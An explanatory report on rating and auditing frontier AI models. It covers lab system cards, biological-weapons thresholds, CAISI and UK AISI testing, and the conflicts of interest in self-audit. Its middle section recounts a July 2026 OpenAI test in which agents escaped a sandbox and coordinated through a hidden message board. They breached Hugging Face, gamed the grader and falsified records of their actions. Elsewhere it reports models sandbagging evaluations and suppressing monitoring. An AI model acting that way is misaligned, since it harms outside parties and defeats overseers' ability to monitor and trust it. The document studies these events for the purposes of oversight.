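# Independent ratings and audits of frontier AI models, and the limits of government testing and lab self-audit

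## What it means to rate an AI model, and who could do it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the current limit of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. A model can therefore stop qualifying without changing, as better models appear. A small number of companies, usually called labs, train frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In an independent rating or audit, someone other than the lab judges how dangerous a model is and how well the lab controls it. The judgement is for people who will never see inside the model, such as government officials, insurers and customers. As of late 2026, the labs still make most of these judgements themselves.

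### What a lab tests and reports

Before a lab releases a model, its staff test what the model can do and how it behaves, and the lab publishes the results in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September and runs to more than 200 pages. It covers the catastrophic risks named in the company's safety policy, skill at cyberattacks, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its makers intend), the model's possible welfare, and general capability. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house and brought in outside testers for some. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later and revised it on three later dates that month, once to correct health-test scores that a misconfiguration had distorted.

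Labs differ in how much they explain about their tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce calls transparency in the field "quite poor overall right now". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge.

Anthropic, for example, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it with catastrophic results. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce world-class specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Anthropic, as a precaution, treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed CB-1.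 It judges that the model has not crossed CB-2, a claim an outsider might reasonably want to check.

### Four ways to check one claim

Evaluation is any activity that measures what a model can do or tends to do, or how a lab manages risk. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of multiple-choice questions with images on which human experts averaged 0.221. On two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On a test of designing DNA fragments that evade screening at gene-synthesis companies, it met every criterion for only one pathogen in ten. Anthropic also had specialists work with a version of the model without its safeguards and rate the help they got from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable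 expert, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for a world-leading expert.

Anthropic used judgement to get from these numbers to its claim, relying mostly on weaknesses its experts described: poor strategic judgement, few new ideas, and mistakes that take real expertise to catch. A low score can also result from the way a test is set up. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, examines a task in which people had two to three hours to model and design RNA sequences. The AI model had a two-hour limit on tool use and an allowance of one million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), worth about $50. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the resources. If so, the model may be more capable than its score suggests, and the test may make it look safer than it is.

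OpenAI's protein-binding test had a different kind of fault. The model had to pick the working molecules from five candidates without being told how many worked, but some interim versions inferred that only one did because a variable in the test environment had "single_true" in its name. OpenAI found the leak by reading the transcripts and has retired the test.

Verification is the narrower task of confirming that a specific statement is true, for instance that the experts really gave those ratings, or that the version they tested matched the one on sale. This takes records more than laboratory skill, and the outside reviewers had no records. Working from public evidence, they agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. They also noted that the expert ratings may come from fewer than ten people, and that Anthropic had disclosed no third-party assessment of its non-public evidence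 on these weapons. Outsiders did contribute measurements and interpretation. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics worked with Anthropic on two of the automated tests, and Frontier Design Group helped run an exercise for biologists. But Anthropic decided what the evidence showed overall.

An audit includes both activities. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit deserves. An auditor of the CB-2 claim would examine the tests and the records behind them, and then judge whether Anthropic had applied its own threshold properly. That judgement is difficult because the threshold is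 written in words, without a score. When Anthropic published the card for the next version, 5.2, in November, the blogger thezvi agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the model stayed below CB-2, but asked what higher number would have put it above. The complaint is fair, because an auditor has little to check the lab's decision against unless the lab says beforehand what would count as failing.

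A rating is a graded judgement that lets people compare models they cannot inspect. It needs the same test, run the same way on every model, and preferably by the same people. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio scored OpenAI's Astra at 57.8% on the VCT, and Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.1 is 0.58. These scores are not directly comparable, because SecureBio leaves out the questions a model refuses to answer, while Anthropic ran its own updated version of the test. A change of version can reverse a ranking. On Anthropic's old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56; on the new one, they scored 0.55 and 0.59. Anthropic does not think the differences mean much for CB-1, and it is probably right.

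### Model, product and company

The answer also depends on what the checker is judging. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. Mythos is available only to vetted organisations, while Fable is available to everyone behind classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In version 5.2, when the classifiers flag a biology request, a different model, Opus 5, answers it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

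Anthropic will not make the loose claim that "this model gives no serious help with biological weapons" about the model itself, since it treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities. The claim may well be true of the product, Fable, as long as its filters work. A judgement of the company has to cover more: how well it guards the weights against theft, how it vets the organisations that get Mythos, and what its staff do with models the public never sees. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers such matters, including weight security and the monitoring of internal use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the company as a whole, because a model can do harm without ever being released, though whether to rate models or companies is still in dispute.

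### How much the checker can see

With black-box access, a tester can only enter text and read the output, but it still matters a good deal which version of the model they test. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026 with the biology filters switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* explains that, for the next model, the group also had a "railfree" version, one without the usual refusals. A refusal doesn't show what the model knows, and a user who gets round the safeguards, or a thief who takes the weights, may not encounter one.

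Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the reasoning the model writes out before it answers or an account of its training. White-box access includes the weights and the computations inside the model. One argument for this deeper access is that a model might do badly on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI has mostly seen this when the model was instructed to do it, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Still, a black-box tester who sees a low biology score cannot easily rule out deliberate underperformance. Models have also become better at recognising tests. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, which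 Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. This is partly why Anthropic looks inside its models.

An auditor with full access to a model's weights would still know little about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues therefore ask for governance records, interviews with staff, and details of how the lab trains its models and allocates its computing power.

### Who could do the checking

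The lab is the obvious candidate to rate its own model. Its staff know the model best, have full access to it, have the money and computers for large tests, and can hold back a release immediately. But they are not independent. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside labs to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule, as well as ordinary groupthink among close colleagues. How much this matters probably depends on the consequences of the rating. Anthropic kept its expanded biology restrictions in place for Mythos 5.1 even though it judged the model to be below CB-2, so a different verdict might have had fairly little effect on the company. The temptation is greater when crossing a threshold would mean shelving a product.

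A government evaluator does not sell the model and, in principle, has the force of law behind it. The two that come up most often are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Governments also have intelligence services, which know more than any lab about who is trying to build weapons. But NPR reported in September 2026 that no law yet obliges labs to submit to outside evaluation; the European Union's AI Act recommends it for large developers but does not require it. Governments are also short of specialists. The European Commission hired a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI to help monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. As part of the consortium, SecureBio will supply existing biological tests and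 build new ones over three years. Governments have their own interests too, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence.

Private third parties, many of them nonprofits, often know one subject very well. SecureBio tests biology, the company Irregular tests hacking, and METR studies how much models can do on their own. They see models from several labs, so they can compare them. Their access lasts only as long as a lab allows. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra before release, and SecureBio got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, at least 20 business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, told NPR that outside testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice. There are only a few dozen such organisations in the world. Most people with the right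 skills have worked in or near the labs, so evaluators with no ties to the labs are hard to find.

The people who know most about a model have an interest in how it is rated, so a rater without that interest has to work with less knowledge. Giving outsiders more access helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because whoever grants the access can withdraw it. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the labs' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

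Arrangements for checking labs differ mainly in four ways. The first is who chooses and pays the checker. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no payment for other engagements, and accepts no money that depends on the findings. The lab still decides whether to invite it back.

Second, a description of the checker's access has to include the version of the model, the state of its filters, the number of days the checker had and the company records they could see, because a shortfall in any one of these can undermine the rest.

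The third question is what may be published. Some findings about pathogens should stay secret no matter who makes them, and labs have real trade secrets. SecureBio lets a developer read its report before publication and mark confidential business information for removal. It does not let the developer cut unfavourable results, and it tells readers whether any redaction materially affects the conclusions.

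The last question is what happens after a bad result. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, an analysis from the US advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, cites the law as a warning because its scope appears to have been too narrow to change much in how employers behave. For frontier models, the consequences have so far been largely up to the labs. Anthropic says its outside testers' findings contribute to its decisions about risk and launch. If one of those testers had concluded that Mythos 5.1 could replace a leading weapons specialist, Anthropic would still have decided whether to believe it.

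## OpenAI's own safety checks and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI sets the rules for when one of its models is too dangerous to release, runs most of the tests, and decides whether the model has passed. In July 2026, during one of those tests, copies of two OpenAI models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Few failures of a lab's self-audit are publicly documented in such detail, and OpenAI supplied most of the information.

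### How OpenAI judges its own models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a capability if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The risk must also be measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Each kind of capability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI promises not to deploy it without adequate safeguards. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat, so it needs safeguards even while OpenAI is developing it.

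OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, approves the analysis behind the thresholds and recommends safeguards. Top management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Academics, industry bodies and the US government may advise on which risks to track but have no vote.

OpenAI has added safety steps since July. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which the company published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. The company says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards. However, OpenAI does not commit to having the advisory group review these decisions,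 stating only that the group "may" do so.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how much its safety checks depend on its own judgement. OpenAI's framework rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company decided on 7 August that Astra might qualify. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, the threshold had been theoretical until then. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI tightened its monitoring and security, and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the finding.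 The new safeguards may well have been adequate, but OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, assessed Astra against it, specified the safeguards and judged that they were enough.

The public gets a system card and a shorter summary. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra puts the Critical rating first, which is to the company's credit. OpenAI can change the tests after release. In one of its September revisions to Astra's card, OpenAI said it had updated some of the alignment tests, and it put results on the new versions in an appendix.

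Outsiders have few ways to settle whether OpenAI has broken its rules. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog accused the company in February 2026 of violating California's new AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI denied it. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a lab runs less risk of being found in violation if its rules are vague.

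### What happened in July 2026

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit a software weakness. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its models could be, so it switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the models off the open internet. From 7 July, its researchers started tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that work on their own with software tools. Most of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

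Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of them, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant them to work alone, but they found they could leave each other messages in a shared internal service for downloading software, which they also used to reach the internet. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials publicly exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

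The agents did not need to do any of this to get a high score. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the correct answers. They had also read the published description of ExploitGym and took it to mean that a grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for clues about the grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and an agent that submitted its answer would have passed. The missing check also made the test a weaker measure of hacking skill, because OpenAI's scoring would have counted agents that cheated as skilled hackers.

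### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble several times before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were communicating in the same way. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents overloaded the software service and brought it down. The next day responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the routes they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Agents built a new one on 8 July.

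The June decision is probably the most troubling, because the responders had already connected the activity to the test and to the message board. The advice to carry on might have come from commercial pressure or from too much faith in the sandbox. OpenAI has since conceded that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

Hugging Face dealt with the attack before OpenAI knew about it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. It began investigating only after an alert on 19 July about a separate intrusion by agents into its own systems. By 20 July, nine days after the first break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI staff had connected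 the two intrusions, and the company announced the link a day later.

OpenAI already had monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running the software on these tests. It had concentrated the software on staff use of its models and on its main training runs, which it considered riskier. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents were remarkably frank in their reasoning, but the estimate is OpenAI's own, and the company improved its monitors with hindsight. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that two researchers, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, found gaps in the system OpenAI used in July to watch its internal agents. That project was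 separate from METR's review of the Hugging Face incident.

The new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the work it monitors. This gives a lab an incentive to monitor less, because it could use the same computing power to improve its next model.

Before the incident, OpenAI had warned in its 2025 framework that models able to get around sandboxes or monitoring could undermine its ability to track every other risk. But the safeguards it required against such behaviour applied to "large-scale internal deployment", and it is not obvious that a test counts as deployment.

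### The outside review

At first, outsiders depended on OpenAI for the facts. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged questions about it because the company was still investigating. OpenAI (2026) had promised a technical report, and on 29 July it added that METR and Redwood would assess the models' behavior.

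*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. A few agents coordinated the rest. Some gave up their own chance of passing to test a cheat for the others. At the attack's height, over 90% of the agents using the board took part, even though agents wrote in their reasoning that it was unethical or outside their task. Many also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. In the cases the reviewers saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated grader and showed no sign of trying to fool people.

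According to OpenAI's technical report, none of the attempts the company observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs its graders and monitors use. But in their review, Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which an agent had made the record show something other than what it had done. These were small, obvious experiments, and both statements may be true if the monitors use different logs from those the reviewers read. A government relying on such logs would want this apparent discrepancy resolved. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no remit to check it.

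The reviewers had generous access in some ways, but the review's scope was limited. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit to its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts, long interviews with nine researchers, and free use of its models, which they value at about $400,000. They took no payment. OpenAI restricted the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the intrusion into its own systems on 19 July. Both sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The questions did not cover how well the safeguards had worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how OpenAI had investigated, or whether its fixes would help. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the engagement, and it removed some detail about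 how it had trained and used the research model. The reviewers say they marked the important cuts.

The reviewers also had to take much on trust. OpenAI selected the first batch of transcripts, and the reviewers could not run the research model themselves. Three people could not read all the material, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. Wijk and colleagues found it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Despite these limits, they could explain in detail what the agents did. They could say very little about why OpenAI had failed to stop the agents, which is probably the more useful question for anyone deciding how far to trust a lab's self-audit.

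Platformer pointed out that no US rule required OpenAI to publish as much as it did. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and examine their training data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. OpenAI has since agreed to let several outside assessors work inside the company.

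### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested agents under strict controls while it ignored or missed signs that they were escaping.

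Bonta calls the attack one of 80 known incidents. The figure comes from OpenAI, which told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks and that no court has ruled on any of the claims. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

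The state wants a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. Courts can count violations in other ways, but the order and the surrender of profits are likely to matter more than the penalties.

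OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab has identified. Pusateri pointed to OpenAI's published reports, stronger safeguards and new system for identifying misbehaviour by agents, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In September OpenAI had also promised to lean towards disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. The lawsuit could make that promise harder to keep, because a lab whose reports are quoted against it in court has a reason to report less, unless the law punishes non-disclosure more heavily.

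### How much the conflict of interest explains

The main argument against self-audit is that a company with money at stake will judge itself leniently. It could loosen its rules, avoid searching thoroughly for problems, interpret unclear results in its own favor, or withhold bad results.

Labs have rewritten their own safety rules. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, a level of protection for more dangerous models, before it trained models that needed the level below, ASL-3. It had changed that promise by May 2025, when it first released a model under ASL-3. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried on. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When OpenAI revised the framework in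 2025, it also stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

Some revisions make the rules stricter. Since July, OpenAI has required monitoring of many previously unmonitored runs, and it plans to rewrite the framework to match. A rule fixed in 2023 would suit the models of 2026 poorly. But it is hard to hold a company to a standard it can change just before having to meet it.

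Boeing is the usual example of a company withholding bad test results. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators for the US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld a worrying test result from the agency. In a simulator, a company test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken activation of the flight-control software later implicated in both crashes, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the responding Boeing employees who did certification work said they perceived potential undue pressure. Boeing's checkers knew the aircraft very well, but that did not help when the information failed to reach the regulator, which at least had the power to ground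 the plane.

A strong argument for self-audit is that only OpenAI could have reconstructed what its agents did, because it had the logs, the models and the people who had built the system. The outside reviewers worked mostly from what OpenAI gave them. Labs also publish findings that hurt them. In September 2026 Anthropic released *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still concluded that the models had behaved badly, because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

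This is evidence of candour, though it has limits. All four cases involved outside systems whose owners might have discovered the intrusions, and Anthropic's finding that the models had not tried to conceal anything is also a self-assessment. OpenAI could hardly have kept its case secret, because Hugging Face had gone public five days earlier and its investigation had turned up an OpenAI address. Disclosures like these show little about how a lab handles a bad result that no outsider could find.

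The public record of the July incident suggests that OpenAI did not look hard enough, more than that it hid results. OpenAI left its monitors off for tests it considered less risky, and warnings did not reach the right people. Honest organisations make such mistakes too, and an outside auditor might also have trusted the sandbox. But an auditor with no launch schedule to meet would have had less reason to let the run continue on 27 June.

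### What a reported pass is worth

A calculation shows why hidden failures matter. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models are unsafe, and that the tests catch 90% of the unsafe models and never fail a safe one. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The tests catch 180 unsafe models and miss 20. If the labs report every failure, 820 models pass, including those 20. A model that passes therefore has a 2.4% chance of being unsafe, down from 20% before the test.

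Suppose that labs report half of the failures as passes. That adds 90 unsafe models to the 20 that the tests missed, so 110 of the 910 models with a pass are unsafe. The chance that a model with a pass is unsafe rises fivefold, to about 12%, even though the tests are as good as before.

In general, if a share p of models is unsafe, tests catch a share c of those, and labs hide a share h of the failures, the chance that a model with a reported pass is unsafe is p(1 − c(1 − h)) / (1 − pc(1 − h)). If labs hide every failure, the chance stays at p, here 20%. Better tests do little to make up for hidden failures. If labs hide half the failures, even a perfect test leaves an 11% chance, the same as a test that catches only half of the unsafe models when labs report every failure.

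A lab can hide a failed test without lying. It can decide that the test was faulty, change it and run it again, and sometimes it will be right to do so. The public cannot tell from a list of passed tests whether the lab's tests miss half of the unsafe models or the lab hides half of the failures they find. To find out, an outsider would need a record of every test the lab ran, including the ones it abandoned or repeated.

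## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models for the US government, some of them before release. CAISI is a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. Labs voluntarily give CAISI versions of their models that the public never gets, and CAISI cannot make them act on what it finds.

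The Biden administration created the office as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and shifted its focus from "safety" towards "innovation", according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The office was renamed again in autumn 2026, after an executive order directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* gives the new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The first renaming seems to have changed the office's daily work little. In July 2026, two people familiar with the office told Transformer, for *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, that it was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden.

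CAISI announced its first agreements with labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that it has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow testing before and after release, and developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can work in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The total is hard to interpret, because a quick run through a few benchmarks and a month of adversarial testing might each count as one evaluation. Later that month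 the Commerce Department removed a section about the new agreements from its website, and Transformer reports that it gave no explanation.

### Two published evaluations

CAISI's most detailed recent report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026), covers a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI evaluated the model on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, which it chose before it saw the results. Two of the benchmarks were not public, so DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained the model on their questions.

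CAISI combined the scores using an approach inspired by item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of different difficulty. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results. On its scale, a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving any task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

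DeepSeek's own figures put V4 level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI, which also used private tests, put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old, so its estimate of V4's lag was about six months longer. The gap between V4 and the best American model was small on well-known public tests and large on private ones. V4 scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench, a private test built by CAISI in which models rewrite software tools in a different programming language.

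An American agency has an interest in finding that American models are ahead. CAISI chose the tests in advance and published a result that favored DeepSeek, both of which offer some protection against bias. It found that V4 was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to check that it had set up the model properly.

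The eight-month figure still depends partly on CAISI's decision to give all five fields equal weight, which other evaluators might not do. One cybersecurity test therefore counted as much as three mathematics tests. V4 scored at least 96% on all three mathematics tests but only 32% on the cybersecurity test, a score CAISI estimated from a subset of the tasks. For an official worried mainly about cyberattacks, the cybersecurity result is more useful than the average. The report also mostly covers what the model can do, and covers little about how easily people could misuse it.

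In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, came closer to addressing that question when they jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In ExploitBench, a model gets a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and tries to turn it into a working attack. K3 achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models averaged 20. The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5.

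K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the network attack, and it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a way in. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

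The two institutes published these results quickly, a week after K3's release and four days before Moonshot's self-imposed deadline for releasing the weights. This gave network defenders a little warning, though neither institute could make Moonshot delay the release.

### Money, staff and computing power

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology, spread over two years, which brings this year's money to about $15 million. UK AISI gets between five and eight times as much, depending on whether the loan is counted. OpenAI gave the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face incident free use of its models worth about $400,000. Paying for that much use would take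 4% of CAISI's annual appropriation, not including staff pay.

CAISI has a small but skilled staff. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that the office is widely regarded as having some of the best technical talent in Washington. Keeping such people is difficult. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested that they come into government for "tours of duty". This would bring in recent knowledge of how labs work, but people who expect to return to a lab may not want to offend it.

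CAISI gets some help from companies. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. The questions, such as how to synthesise a particular protein, have both legitimate and dangerous uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about two thirds. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered anyway. Such a partnership gives the government a test that it might not have been able to afford alone, but CAISI then relies on a company for part of its judgement.

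There is less public evidence about CAISI's computing power. It ran DeepSeek V4 on advanced Nvidia chips in the cloud, so it at least has access to hardware that can run a large model. It also limited how much text each model could process per task. CAISI has noted that its scores on one popular programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably in part because of those limits. Such limits make comparisons fair, but a low limit can hide what a model can do, as with the RNA task in Anthropic's tests. The limits will matter more as models get better at using long runs.

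### Access without authority

CAISI's access to unreleased models without their safeguards is probably its greatest strength, but it is hard to judge from outside how well CAISI uses it. Transformer notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This suggests CAISI may not be using its access well, though it may have reported problems privately or through classified channels.

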